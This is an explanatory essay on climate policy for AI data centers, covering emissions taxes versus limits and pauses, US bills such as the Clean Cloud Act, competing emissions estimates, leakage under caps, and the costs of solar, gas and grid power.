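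Yglesias imagines a National Cancer Shield, a machine that prevents every cancer in America as long as it runs and needs 100 TWh of new electricity a year. The country should build it, even if gas supplies much of the power. At the average emissions rate for data centers worldwide, the shield would emit about 36 million tonnes a year. At $100 a tonne, that is $3.6 billion of harm a year, far less than ending cancer would be worth. As Yglesias says, AI is not the shield, and people disagree about how much it is worth. An emissions tax would let the shield run but stop a data center that couldn't pay for the damage from its emissions.

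### How a tax separates good projects from bad ones

Companies don't pay for the damage their emissions do to others, so they build some data centers whose damage exceeds their net surplus. About a century ago, the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed a remedy for this kind of problem, a tax equal to the damage. A company that pays the tax builds only if the data center is worth more than the harm. Charging for each tonne also gives the company a reason to cut any tonne it can avoid for less than the tax. The payment is no loss to society, since the government receives it.

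Suppose three planned data centers would produce net surpluses of $0.2 billion, $1 billion and $3 billion a year, all going to their owners, and each center's emissions would do $0.5 billion of damage a year. Building all three would yield a net gain of 4.2 − 1.5 = $2.7 billion a year, while a ban would yield none. If each center were taxed $0.5 billion a year for its emissions, only the two larger ones would be built, for a net gain of 4 − 1 = $3 billion. If each center did $2 billion of damage, only the largest would be worth building.

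| Damage per center | Build freely | Ban | Tax equal to the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | $2.7 billion | 0 | $3.0 billion |
| $2 billion | −$1.8 billion | 0 | $1.0 billion |

A ban does better than unrestricted building when the damage exceeds $1.4 billion per center, the average surplus of the three centers, but it never does better than a correctly set tax.

The tax doesn't have to be exact. When the damage is $0.5 billion, any tax between $0.2 billion and $1 billion leads to the same two centers being built. But a tax of $1.5 billion would also stop the $1 billion center and leave a gain of only $2.5 billion, which is worse than no policy.

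The tax can also lead companies to cut their emissions. If clean power cost each center an extra $0.3 billion, the two larger ones would buy it rather than pay the tax, and the world would gain $3.4 billion at either level of damage.

The example favors the tax because it assumes that owners collect the full value of their data centers, which real owners don't. If $0.6 billion of the $1 billion went to users and to firms that copied the resulting inventions, the owner's $0.4 billion would not cover the tax, and a worthwhile center would not operate. Opponents of a slowdown can fairly raise this objection where AI speeds up research. Economists usually answer that governments should subsidize the research directly, because letting companies pollute for free helps the biggest polluters most.

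### When a limit is safer than a price

A government could instead limit total emissions and issue permits up to the limit. If it knew what it would cost companies to cut emissions, it could set a tax that led to the same total. *Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, works out whether a tax or a limit is better when the government doesn't know those costs.

Suppose each tonne of emissions does $100 of harm. Officials expect the cheapest cuts to cost $50 a tonne, with the cost rising by $5 for each million tonnes cut, so that it reaches $100 at 10 million tonnes. They can set a limit that requires a cut of 10 million tonnes, or a tax of $100 a tonne. If every cut turns out to cost $30 a tonne more than expected, companies facing the tax cut 4 million tonnes and pay the tax on the rest. This is the best outcome, because further cuts would cost more than $100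 a tonne. Under the limit, companies must cut all 10 million tonnes, and the last 6 million cost $90 million more than the harm they prevent. If cuts instead cost $30 a tonne less than expected, companies cut 16 million tonnes under the tax but only 10 million under the limit, which forgoes $90 million in net benefits.

A tax works better here because each tonne does the same harm. It can work badly when harm jumps at a threshold, as in Weitzman's example of a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. If keeping the river clean took a cut of 10 million tonnes, a tax that produced a cut of 4 million would be a bad mistake. He also imagines an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight might bring too few, so the government should order the number it needs.

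His formula for the advantage of a tax over a limit is:

variance of the cost × (C − B) ÷ (2 × C²)

C is how fast the cost of cutting another tonne rises, and B is how fast the benefit of cutting another tonne falls. If costs are equally likely to be $30 above or below the estimate, the variance is 900. With C at 5 and B at 0, the formula gives 900 × 5 ÷ 50 = 90, which is the $90 million above. When B is larger than C, the result is negative and the limit is safer.

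For carbon, B is close to zero because warming depends on all the carbon dioxide accumulated in the air, so one industry's emissions in one year hardly change the harm done by the next tonne. This is why most economists prefer a carbon tax to permits, as Hill (2024) explains in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*. For greenhouse gases, Newell and Pizer find in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price yields several times the expected net benefit of a limit. Weitzman adds that a price works better when there are many different polluters, because those who can cut cheaply then cut the most. Data centers differ widely in their power supply and their value, which strengthens the case for a tax.

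Weitzman's argument for limits applies to pollution itself. A moratorium limits data centers regardless of how much they emit, so his argument does little to support one on climate grounds. It better supports limits on grid connections, because a power shortage can black out a whole region, and officials who set the connection price slightly too low would not find out in time to prevent it.

### Fees and conditions in Congress

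On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for energy projects and includes provisions to make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need (Geman 2026, *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*). Federal agencies must now work out the details. A sponsor's office expects data centers to pay about $55 billion toward transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under the old policy (Edwards 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*).

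The act applies Pigou's principle to power lines but not to carbon. It eases permits for both gas pipelines and the transmission lines that wind and solar farms need, which is why most environmental groups opposed it and the renewables industry supported it (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). A tech industry official quoted in *Data centers face a sweeping new power regime* (Harder, 2026) warned that tougher rules for data centers on the grid could encourage developers to generate their own power off-grid. Much of that power would come from gas, so charging for the grid but not for carbon could raise emissions.

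Senator Sheldon Whitehouse had already proposed a carbon fee when he and Senator John Fetterman introduced the *Clean Cloud Act of 2025*, which Whitehouse described to Axios as "a marker for where this industry needs to be". Representative Steve Cohen later introduced a House version. Neither bill has become law.

The Clean Cloud Act covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines with more than 100 kilowatts of computing equipment. Each region's baseline starts at its grid's average emissions per kilowatt-hour in 2026 and falls in equal steps to zero in 2035. Facilities pay only for emissions above the baseline. The fee starts at $20 a ton and rises each year by $10 plus inflation, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's summary, *The Clean Cloud Act*.

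If its grid never got cleaner, the 50-megawatt center that emits 160,000 tonnes a year would pay nothing in 2026, because its emissions match the baseline. In 2027 it would pay $30 a tonne on 11 percent of them, or about $530,000. By 2035 it would pay $110 a tonne, before inflation, on everything it emits, or $17.6 million. That is slightly more than the $16 million of damage it does at $100 a tonne. The early fees would reward a company for choosing cleaner power but would hardly affect whether it built, so some centers that do more harm than good would still open.

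Another proposal would tax the industry without regard to its emissions. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would take a low single-digit percentage of data centers' gross receipts and end several of their tax breaks. A center running on hydropower would pay as much as one with the same sales running on coal. The tax is meant to raise money for displaced workers, and it gives companies no reason to cut emissions. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht warns anyone who cares about output not to tax computing at all. That objection doesn't apply to a tax on pollution, because a company can pollute less without computing less.

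Other bills set conditions, such as the PRICE Act, which Representatives Rob Menendez and Greg Casar introduced in January (Portuondo, 2026, *Democrats target data centers' energy, water use*). It would make data centers generate their own clean energy and switch entirely to renewable sources by 2040, according to a statement by Menendez on Capitol Releases. Officials can set such a standard without estimating the damage per tonne, but companies must meet it whatever it costs. If clean power cost each center in the example $0.8 billion more and the damage were $0.5 billion, the standard would leave a gain of $2.4 billion, compared with $3 billion under the tax.

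A draft bill from Senator Markey's office would bar anyone from building a data center without a federal certificate that it will not harm the public. Officials would have to judge every project without the information that campaigners now complain is missing.

### Votes, leakage and measurement

Carbon taxes are unpopular because people expect to pay more for fuel. Yglesias thinks a carbon tax on data centers could be an exception, since voters dislike data centers and would see no new charge on their own bills. Congress has now voted to make the industry pay some costs, by 62 to 33 in the Senate and 249 to 176 in the House. But that law promises voters lower electricity bills, whereas most of the people a carbon tax would protect cannot vote in American elections. Some of the tax's cost would also reach users through higher AI prices.

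A tax in one state or country can also cause leakage, in which companies move their emissions elsewhere. In *AI ought to pay a price for its environmental damage*, Gongloff reports the view of Robert Bikel, who teaches at Pepperdine University's business school, that companies will treat a low tax as just another cost and respond to a high one by building elsewhere. If the tax equals the damage, it is fine for a company to pay it and keep operating, because that shows the center is worth more than the harm. Moving is a real problem, but it is worse under a ban. A company will move to escape a tax only if moving costs less than the tax, but it will move to escape a ban if moving costs less than the center's whole surplus. If moving cost $0.6 billion a year, both of the valuable centers in the example would stay and pay a tax of $0.5 billion, but a ban would drive both away.

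Senator Martin Heinrich, another sponsor of the new law, opposes moratoriums because they push data centers "to the places with the lowest standards", he told E&E News in *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*. To limit leakage abroad, Yglesias would penalize American companies that use foreign data centers where no carbon tax applies.

Charging only one industry for emissions can also shift them to other customers on the grid. A data center could buy the output of an old nuclear plant and count its power as clean while the plant's former customers switch to gas. The Clean Cloud Act therefore generally counts purchased power as clean only if it comes from a new source or one that would otherwise have closed, or if the power would otherwise have gone to waste. The power must also be deliverable to the data center and, from 2028, be generated in the same hour it is used. The fee also covers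 generators on a data center's own site, so a center could not avoid it by leaving the grid.

Measuring emissions from the grid is harder. The bill would assign each center its utility's average fuel mix, but the harm depends on marginal emissions, those from the extra power generated to serve the center, which can be much higher. Yglesias says this problem is solvable and thinks the tax would be a good idea even with imperfect calculations. The three-center example supports him, since a wide range of taxes leads to the same choice of two centers. The bill would also make each center's fuel mix and emissions rate public, which would answer some of the campaigners' complaints about secrecy, though each center's electricity use would stay confidential.

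A tax can make companies take account of the harm without compensating anyone who suffers it. Yglesias worries that warming will hurt the tropics most, where people in countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh can't move to a colder city. The Clean Cloud Act would spend a quarter of its revenue on Americans' electricity bills and most of the rest on energy storage and clean power. Laurence Tubiana, who helped craft the Paris climate agreement, has suggested taxing AI to pay for adapting to climate change, which would direct more of the money to the people harmed. But no payment restores a life or a species, and the tax reflects such losses only if the estimate of damage per tonne includes them.

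### If no tax can pass

Representative Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he would consider pushing for a moratorium if Congress can't pass federal guardrails. A pause would then be partly a way to force a deal. In the example with $0.5 billion of damage per center, a one-year pause on all three would cost $2.7 billion, and a tax would be worth only $0.3 billion a year more than free building, so even a pause that was certain to produce the tax would take nine years to pay for itself. With $2 billion of damage per center, the pause would save $1.8 billion in its own year, and the tax would be worth $2.8 billion more than free building in every later year. Using a pause as a threat therefore makes sense only if the damage is large compared with what the centers are worth.

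Instead of stopping everything, a state that can't pass a tax could require new clean power as a condition of connection, or cap the number of new centers and auction the places. In the example with $0.5 billion of damage, a state that auctioned two places would sell them to the $1 billion and $3 billion centers and gain the same $3 billion as with the tax. The federal bill, as introduced, would have explicitly let states allocate access to electricity competitively. But connections would go to the highest bidders, however dirty their power, so a state that wanted to cut carbon would have to auction tonnes of emissions instead of connections.

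## How much carbon a slowdown would avoid

A state needs to know how many tonnes of emissions each data center causes before it can tax them or auction permits for them. Anyone judging a pause by its effect on the climate needs the same figure. American operators rarely publish how much electricity a site uses, so researchers estimate it from external evidence.

### What the existing centers emit

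In November 2026 a Harvard team published a study in *Nature Sustainability* of 403 hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, which host cloud computing and AI. No public list of these centers existed, so the researchers compiled one and checked every site against satellite images (Dominici, 2026, *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*). They couldn't observe how heavily each center was used, so they modeled several scenarios for the year from May 2024 to April 2025. The scenarios put the centers' electricity use between 68 and 99 TWh, with a central estimate of 82 TWh, or 1.8 percent of American electricity.

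The team then assumed that each center drew on the same mix of power plants as the rest of its regional grid. On that basis, fossil fuels supplied 54 percent of the power, and the centers emitted 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (range 21 to 31 million), about as much as Denmark emits in a year.

The centers' electricity emitted 314 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, slightly below the national average of 348, according to EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026). An earlier Harvard study, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, put the carbon intensity of data centers' electricity 48 percent above the national average. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which centers researchers include and which power plants they assign to them.

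The figure of 25.7 million tonnes is too low for the whole industry because the study omits smaller data centers and some hyperscale ones, and its data end in April 2025. Emily Atkin, a climate journalist, calls the number "almost certainly a massive, massive undercount" and blames governments for letting companies disclose so little.

Data centers of every kind used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026). If the data centers outside the Harvard study ran on similar power, total emissions would be about 63 million tonnes. *Data Centers Carbon Emissions at Crossroads* (Maji, Hanafy and colleagues) gives a similar total for 2023, 61.6 million tonnes. On this rough check, the Harvard study probably captured about two fifths of the industry, and its number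 for that part looks reasonable.

Other totals differ mainly because they count different things. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) covers only AI servers, while Muller's study of the American economy includes cryptocurrency mines.

| Estimate | What it counts | Million tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
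| Harvard study | Electricity for 403 large US centers, to April 2025 | 25.7 (21–31) |
| Xiao and colleagues | Additional emissions from US AI servers, up to 2030 | 24–44 |
| Maji and colleagues | Electricity for all US centers in 2024, including the building of power plants and supply of fuel | 64.6–92.2 |
| Muller | About 2,800 US centers, all greenhouse gases | about 105 |

Estimates also depend on the emissions rate a researcher picks for the grid. For the same 2023 electricity use, Maji and colleagues get 61.6 million tonnes with a rate of 350 grams per kilowatt-hour and 72.1 million with another data provider's rate of 410.

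Companies' own totals can be much lower because accounting rules let them count the clean power they buy. Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* describes a "location-based" figure that ignores Google's clean power contracts and a "market-based" one that includes them. The owner of the 50-megawatt center that emits 160,000 tonnes a year would report all of them under the first method but could report almost none under the second, even if the purchased power came from wind farms that would have run anyway. The choice of method doesn't fully explain the industry's rising numbers. No company examined in Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* could say unequivocally that it had cut emissions by any plausible measure.

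### What one more data center adds

The Harvard team used average emissions, which assign each data center a share of the emissions from every plant on its grid, including nuclear plants and dams. Even a perfect count of this kind would not show how much carbon a pause avoids. If the 403 centers had shut down, the nuclear plants and dams would have kept running while gas and coal plants burned less fuel. The emissions avoided when demand falls are called marginal emissions, and they are usually higher than the average. The centers would have caused about 33 million tonnes if gas plants had supplied all 82 TWh, and about 42 million if coal had supplied a fifth of it and gas the rest.

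Those figures use the emission rates in Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, which work out to 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour for an efficient gas plant and 0.93 for coal, excluding methane leaks. Emissions from the 50-megawatt center therefore depend heavily on the source of the extra power.

| Source of the extra power | Tonnes per megawatt-hour | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| New wind, solar or nuclear plant | about 0 | about 0 |
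| Average for the world's data centers | 0.36 | 160,000 |
| Gas plant | 0.40 | 175,000 |
| Coal plant | 0.93 | 410,000 |

Over a few hours, extra power comes from whichever existing plant can produce more, which in the United States is usually a gas plant. The emissions from each extra unit of power, called locational marginal emissions, vary with time and place. On a windy night, in a region with more wind power than its lines can carry away, extra demand may cause no emissions. A company can therefore cut its carbon by moving computing jobs to cleaner places and hours. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025), by researchers at MIT, lists this approach alongside building near clean power and paying for new clean plants.

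Over several years, a data center also changes which power plants exist. A utility that expects the demand may build a gas plant, or may keep a coal plant open, as Georgia Power decided in 2025 to do with units it had planned to retire. Or the data center's operator may pay for clean power that nobody would otherwise have produced. Microsoft's contract to buy electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, for example, led the owner to decide to restart it.

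Hourly marginal rates miss these effects, so careful estimates for the same data center can range from zero to 410,000 tonnes a year. If a pause stops a data center powered by a coal plant that was saved from closure, it avoids more than twice the amount calculated from the average. Stopping a data center that would have revived a reactor could even raise emissions, because the reactor might have kept supplying the grid after the data center closed.

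### The claim of 662 million tons

The largest figure campaigners cite is for power plants that mostly have not been built. Nelder writes that planned American data centers could add up to 662 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, equal to 45 percent of the U.S. power industry's emissions. The figure comes from *The Power Behind AI* (2026), in which the Environmental Integrity Project, a Washington nonprofit, counted 74 gas plants planned for data centers. The group's press release, *74 Gas Power Plants Proposed for U.S. Data Centers*, gives their combined capacity as 143 gigawatts.

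If plants with 143 gigawatts of capacity ran every hour of the year, they would produce about 1,250 TWh, more than the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use in 2030. Even then, at 0.40 tonnes per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 500 million tonnes. The report's figure is higher, about 600 million tonnes if its tons are American short tons. To emit that much, the plants would have to run nonstop and be less efficient than a good modern gas plant.

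So 662 million tons is best understood as an upper limit, like the amounts in air permits. A permit for GW Ranch in Pecos County allows up to 33 million tons a year, according to The Texas Tribune. Actual emissions would be lower, since a data center that makes its own power needs spare turbines in case one fails, and they can't all run at full power.

Other estimates imply far less carbon per gigawatt. Bloomberg estimated that 126 gigawatts of plants, running at rates typical of the industry, would emit 318 million tonnes, or 2.5 million per gigawatt. The Environmental Integrity Project itself used a lower rate a year earlier, when it estimated that 58 gigawatts of gas plants planned in Texas would emit 115 million tonnes, or 2 million per gigawatt (Texas Tribune, 2025). At those rates, the 143 gigawatts would emit between 285 and 360 million tonnes.

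That still assumes that companies build everything they propose. In Texas, industry observers expected much less gas capacity than companies had proposed, according to S&P Global's *Texas emissions may soar with 'gas plant boom,' EIP says* (2025). Turbines are also scarce. Orders are backed up to 2032, according to Udinmwen's *US AI data centers could match Mexico's total CO2 output by 2030* (2026), which makes the 2030 in that title hard to believe. If developers finish the 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas that the IEA thinks possible by 2030, the plants would emit about 40 to 70 million tonnes a year at Bloomberg's rate. That is around a tenth of the widely cited figure, but more than the Harvard team's total for all 403 hyperscale centers.

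### Delay and avoidance

A pause that only delays a data center avoids very little climate harm. If the 50-megawatt center opens a year late, runs for its full 20 years on the same power, and closes a year late, it emits exactly as much as it would have without the pause. The only benefit is that the harm happens later.

If a tonne does $100 of harm this year and the cost per tonne rises 2 percent a year, the same tonne does $102 of harm next year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, $102 next year is worth $99.03 now, so a year's delay saves 97 cents on every $100, or about 1 percent. The center's emissions over 20 years do harm worth about $292 million today, and the delay saves $2.8 million. Counting the first year's 160,000 tonnes as avoided would give $16 million, nearly six times the actual saving. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the delay would save nothing.

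For a larger saving, the pause has to make the power cleaner or stop some centers for good. The share of the damage that a one-year pause avoids is:

1 − (1 − canceled share) × (1 − fall in the emissions rate) × 1.02 ÷ 1.03

| What happens during the year | Share of damage avoided |
|---|---|
| Every center opens a year later on the same power | 1% |
| The power becomes 2.2% cleaner | 3% |
| One center in five never opens | 21% |
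| Every center opens a year later on new clean power | about 100% |

The 2.2 percent is the average yearly fall that Maji and colleagues calculate for the carbon intensity of American electricity between 2017 and 2024. It reflects the grid's average rate, so if a gas plant would supply the center in either year, the marginal rate hasn't changed and the saving falls back to 1 percent. A delay saves more when a law will make the power clean by a fixed date, because the center then runs for one less year on dirty power. If 20 such years remain, the delay saves about 5 percent.

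Gas plants matter so much to the case for a pause because, once one is built, its owner has less reason to switch to clean power. Before building, a developer compares the full cost of gas power with the full cost of clean power. Afterwards the construction money is spent, and clean power has to compete with only the cost of fuel and running the plant. Suppose gas power costs $70 per megawatt-hour, of which $30 is for fuel and running the plant, and steady clean power costs $60. A developer who hasn't built yet should choose clean power, but one who has already built the gas plant saves $30 per megawatt-hour by continuing to burn gas, and it would take a carbon price of $75 a tonne to change that.

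Economists call this lock-in. A year's pause would avoid more than 5 million tonnes if it led the 50-megawatt center to choose clean power over a gas plant that would have run for 30 years. Nelder worries especially about plants on data centers' own sites, where utility regulators generally have no authority. But lock-in is not complete, because an owner can later connect to the grid and keep the gas plant for emergencies, and a stricter law can close the plant early.

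A related argument concerns the world's carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. *Why the Timing of AI Deployment Matters for the Carbon Budget* summarizes a 2026 paper that models what happens when AI grows faster than clean power. The paper's central idea is "carbon debt", which arises because AI causes emissions now, while any reductions it helps achieve come later. If a data center emitted 800,000 tonnes in its first five years and then helped to avoid a net 80,000 tonnes a year, it would take ten more years to break even.

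The argument is strongest when the later savings are doubtful, since they may never offset the early emissions. It gives little support to delay alone, because a tonne emitted next year uses up as much of the carbon budget as a tonne emitted today, and warming depends mostly on total emissions. The researchers call for faster clean power, better efficiency and open accounting, and say they are not arguing against AI.

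### Where blocked data centers go

Some canceled projects are built elsewhere and produce their emissions there. This leakage is easier for computing than for most industries, because a chatbot's answer can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second. Leakage also depends on whether chips or power are scarcer. If chips are scarcer, those that can't go to New York will go to Ohio or overseas, and a local pause hardly changes how many are running. If power is scarcer, some chips will wait in a warehouse, and the pause does reduce emissions. Several governments tried limits before the American ones, and their experience gives some evidence about leakage.

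Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when data centers used about 7 percent of its electricity, and has allowed only limited growth since 2022. Developers then built hundreds of megawatts just across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor, which had almost none before. Singapore gets nearly all its power from gas and emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, while Malaysia emits more than 0.6. A center that moves to Johor therefore emits about 50 percent more, and if more than two thirds of the blocked computing moved there, Singapore's limit raised the world's emissions. Nobody knows whether that much moved, because Johor also had cheap land and power, and demand for AI took off after 2022, so many of those centers might have been built there anyway.

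In Dublin, the grid operator has in effect refused most new data centers since about 2021 because it feared power shortages. Data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity still rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, mainly because those with existing contracts kept growing. Some developers asked for gas connections to generate their own power. This would be leakage within Ireland, because it would move demand from a grid with a lot of wind power to generators that burn only gas.

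Amsterdam and a neighboring municipality paused new data centers for about a year in 2019, and in 2022 the Dutch government restricted the largest ones to a few places. That year Meta gave up a huge data center project in the Dutch town of Zeewolde and announced another in Spain. Meta never said that the Spanish project replaced the Dutch one, but if it did, the move probably lowered emissions, since Spain's electricity is cleaner on average than the Netherlands'.

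### Limits under a cap

In the European Union, even the size of a data center may make little difference to total emissions. Power plants there need a permit for each tonne they emit, and the EU limits the number of permits and reduces it every year. When a new data center makes a power plant burn more gas, the plant needs more permits, and the price of permits rises until some other power plant or factory emits less. Total emissions stay at the limit, and everyone else who needs permits pays more. By the same reasoning, a halt in Dublin or Amsterdam would free permits for others to use and would not reduce total emissions.

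The cap isn't completely fixed. When many permits go unused, the EU moves some into a reserve and cancels part of it, so a fall in demand for electricity can reduce total emissions. Politicians may also loosen the cap when permit prices are high, and can tighten it more easily when prices are low. Still, the cap offsets most of the effect of lower demand on total emissions, so the direction of leakage matters. A data center that leaves the EU for a country without a cap adds nearly all its emissions to the world's total, while one that moves from Texas to Spain could remove nearly all of its emissions from that total.

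New York's large fossil-fuel plants are under a similar cap, which the state shares with others in the Northeast. Governor Hochul's pause may therefore avoid less carbon than the same pause would in Texas, which has no cap. The northeastern cap doesn't fully limit emissions, though, because it releases extra permits when their price gets high, and New York can import power from states outside it.

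### The data that would settle it

The Harvard team needed satellite images to find the buildings, and the most basic missing information is how much electricity each one uses. Hourly figures would be best, because researchers could then match a data center's demand to the power plants that responded to it. WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) reports that at the UN climate talks in November 2026, Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union launched a pledge for data centers to use clean power and disclose more about their energy, water and emissions. Because the pledge is voluntary, the companies with the worst figures have the least reason to sign.

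Utilities could supply the next piece of evidence by stating which power plants they are building or keeping open because of data centers. They already make that case to state regulators when they ask to charge customers for a plant, though often with the data center customer's name removed.

Researchers know least about what happens to the projects a pause stops. New York could track each application it has put on hold and record whether the developer waited, canceled, moved or switched to on-site gas, and which grid any replacement runs on. Researchers could also compare projects just above the state's 50-megawatt threshold with those just below it, which can still get permits. Some developers will probably shrink their plans to 49 megawatts to avoid the pause, and counting those would also be useful.

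## Whether clean power can arrive in time, and its cost

A pause avoids the most carbon when developers use the time to replace gas plants with clean power. If clean power is cheap and quick to build, a government can require it and give up little of AI's benefit. If it takes years longer to build than gas, the country has to choose between getting the data center sooner and emitting less.

### What holds builders back

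A company can build a data center in one to two years, but connecting it to the grid often takes longer. The utility must study whether its lines can carry the load, then build any new lines and substations needed. In some regions, the wait now exceeds five years. Manufacturers of transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers also have backlogs of several years.

Developers who build their own gas plants face a different queue, for turbines. Manufacturers can produce 50 to 60 gigawatts of them a year, and buyers now wait five years or more, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Data centers are only part of the reason, since nearly 60 percent of orders in 2025 came from outside the United States, where few countries are building many data centers.

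Solar panels and batteries are easier to get, and a large project usually takes 16 to 24 months. A data center that runs entirely on its own solar farm doesn't need the utility's approval, but it needs a lot of land and the permits to build on it. The IEA reports that the large number of data center projects is straining planning and permitting offices.

### The speed-adjusted cost of power

Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley estimated the cost of these delays in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). They modeled a data center with 100,000 AI chips at 4,317 places across the continental United States. The chips train models around the clock and need up to 131 megawatts. The power supply has to meet the full load in at least 99 percent of the year's hours.

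The researchers compared four ways of powering the data center. It could wait for a grid connection and pay the local industrial price, or run its own gas turbines with diesel backup. The other two options use solar panels and batteries, with no grid connection. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, but a conventional solar system converts the power to alternating current and the servers convert it back. A system that stays on direct current wastes less power and needs no inverters to do the first conversion. It costs 18 percent less on average, or about 9 cents less per kilowatt-hour.

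On the cost of electricity alone, the grid usually wins, and gas beats solar in most places for a center this large. Newkirk and colleagues then added the value of the computing that the owner loses while waiting for power. They assumed that solar takes two years, gas about four, and the grid between two and a half and five, depending on the region. They valued each hour of a chip's time at $2.40, the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip. The speed-adjusted cost is:

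(cost of building and running the power supply + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

They discounted both the costs and the electricity at 7 percent a year. The table shows the resulting cost per kilowatt-hour for a site in southeastern Colorado.

| Power supply | Years to build | Lost computing ignored | At $1 per chip-hour | At $2.40 | At $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-current solar and batteries | 2 | $0.29 | $0.47 | $0.73 | $1.03 |
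| Alternating-current solar and batteries | 2 | $0.37 | $0.56 | $0.82 | $1.12 |
| On-site gas | 4 | $0.17 | $0.63 | $1.26 | $1.99 |

Lost computing matters because the chips are worth far more than the power they use. An H100 draws about one kilowatt, including cooling, and rents for $2.40 an hour. At that rate, losing two years of computing from 100,000 chips would cost $4.2 billion, while choosing solar over gas at the Colorado site adds about $100 million a year to the cost of power.

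When the cost of lost computing is included, direct-current solar is the cheapest option in 85 percent of the locations and the grid is cheapest in the rest. If a gas plant takes three years instead of four, solar is still cheapest in 55 percent, gas in 35 percent and the grid in 9 percent. Gas does best in the upper Midwest, Appalachia and the Pacific Northwest, where long cloudy spells make solar expensive. The length of the worst cloudy spell matters more than total sunshine because the batteries have to last through it. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight in a year, but solar costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site.

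### How far to trust the 85 percent

The result depends on the assumed value of lost computing, $2.40 per chip-hour. At $1.61, solar and the grid cost the same at the median location. This break-even value is below $1 in the sunniest regions and above $4 in the cloudiest.

Newkirk and colleagues regard $2.40 as a minimum, since a company that can't get that much value from a chip could rent it out. But the rental price has to cover the chip, the building, the staff and any profit. A company that knows its power will be late can buy the chips later and avoid most of those costs, so it loses less than $2.40 in net surplus. If that surplus is less than two thirds of the rental price, the grid beats solar in more than half of the locations.

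The loss to the world may be smaller still, because while AI chips are scarce, those that one delayed data center can't use will probably run in another. The IEA expects a shortage of the memory these chips need to last at least until the end of 2027.

The result also depends on solar being faster to build than gas. At the Colorado site, a gas plant finished in two years would have a speed-adjusted cost of 65 cents, less than solar's 73. If solar took three years, its cost would rise to $1. Solar could be delayed. Newkirk and colleagues assume that developers can get land without difficulty, but one of their designs, for a 65-megawatt center in southern California, needs 447 megawatts of panels, which would cover about 1,900 acres. Some of the safety equipment for large direct-current systems is also not yet on the market.

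The 85 percent is also a share of land area, so an empty stretch of Nevada counts as much as the same area of northern Virginia. Georgia, where utilities are planning gas plants for data centers, is one of the places where grid power does better.

### What companies are building

Developers plan more than 100 gigawatts of gas plants worldwide to supply data centers directly, most of them in the United States, which suggests that solar is not clearly the best choice. One reason for choosing gas is that data center operators usually want power at least 99.999 percent of the time. That allows about five minutes without it a year, while the solar systems in the study can fall short for up to 88 hours. A company can interrupt training for a few hours, but chatbot users would notice an outage.

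Some developers have also obtained turbines sooner than assumed in the model. The largest project so far to rely mainly on its own generation, in Tennessee, installed more than 400 megawatts of gas turbines in 2024 and 2025 and scaled them back when a grid connection arrived. Other developers plan to use gas in the same way and keep the turbines as backup. This limits emissions only if the connection arrives and the grid's power is cleaner than the turbines'.

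The IEA used satellite images to track 50 gigawatts of planned on-site gas plants for data centers and found that 75 percent of the capacity had not reached even site preparation by February 2026, down from nearly 90 percent a year earlier. It forecasts 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, which would serve only 9 to 20 gigawatts of demand because a 1-gigawatt data center needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines, including spares. The agency doubts that on-site gas will be faster than waiting for the grid, and expects it to cover only 6 to 13 percent of the growth in American data center capacity by 2030.

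The spare turbines also make gas expensive. The IEA estimates that if turbines are available only 85 percent of the time, on-site power in the United States costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. Developers who accept such prices must value speed highly, which supports Newkirk and colleagues' main point even though those developers chose gas.

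### Whether clean-power contracts add clean power

Technology companies also buy a lot of clean power on paper. They signed about 40 percent of the world's corporate renewable power contracts in 2025, and data center companies' renewable contracts now equal almost half of the sector's power use.

The power that reaches data centers is dirtier. According to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, about 30 percent of it comes from coal, 27 percent from renewables, 26 percent from gas and 15 percent from nuclear. These shares reflect the mix on each local grid, regardless of who has contracted for the power.

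A contract to buy clean power cuts emissions only if the plant would not run without it. For example, a bank may refuse to lend a developer the money for a wind farm until the developer has a guaranteed buyer.

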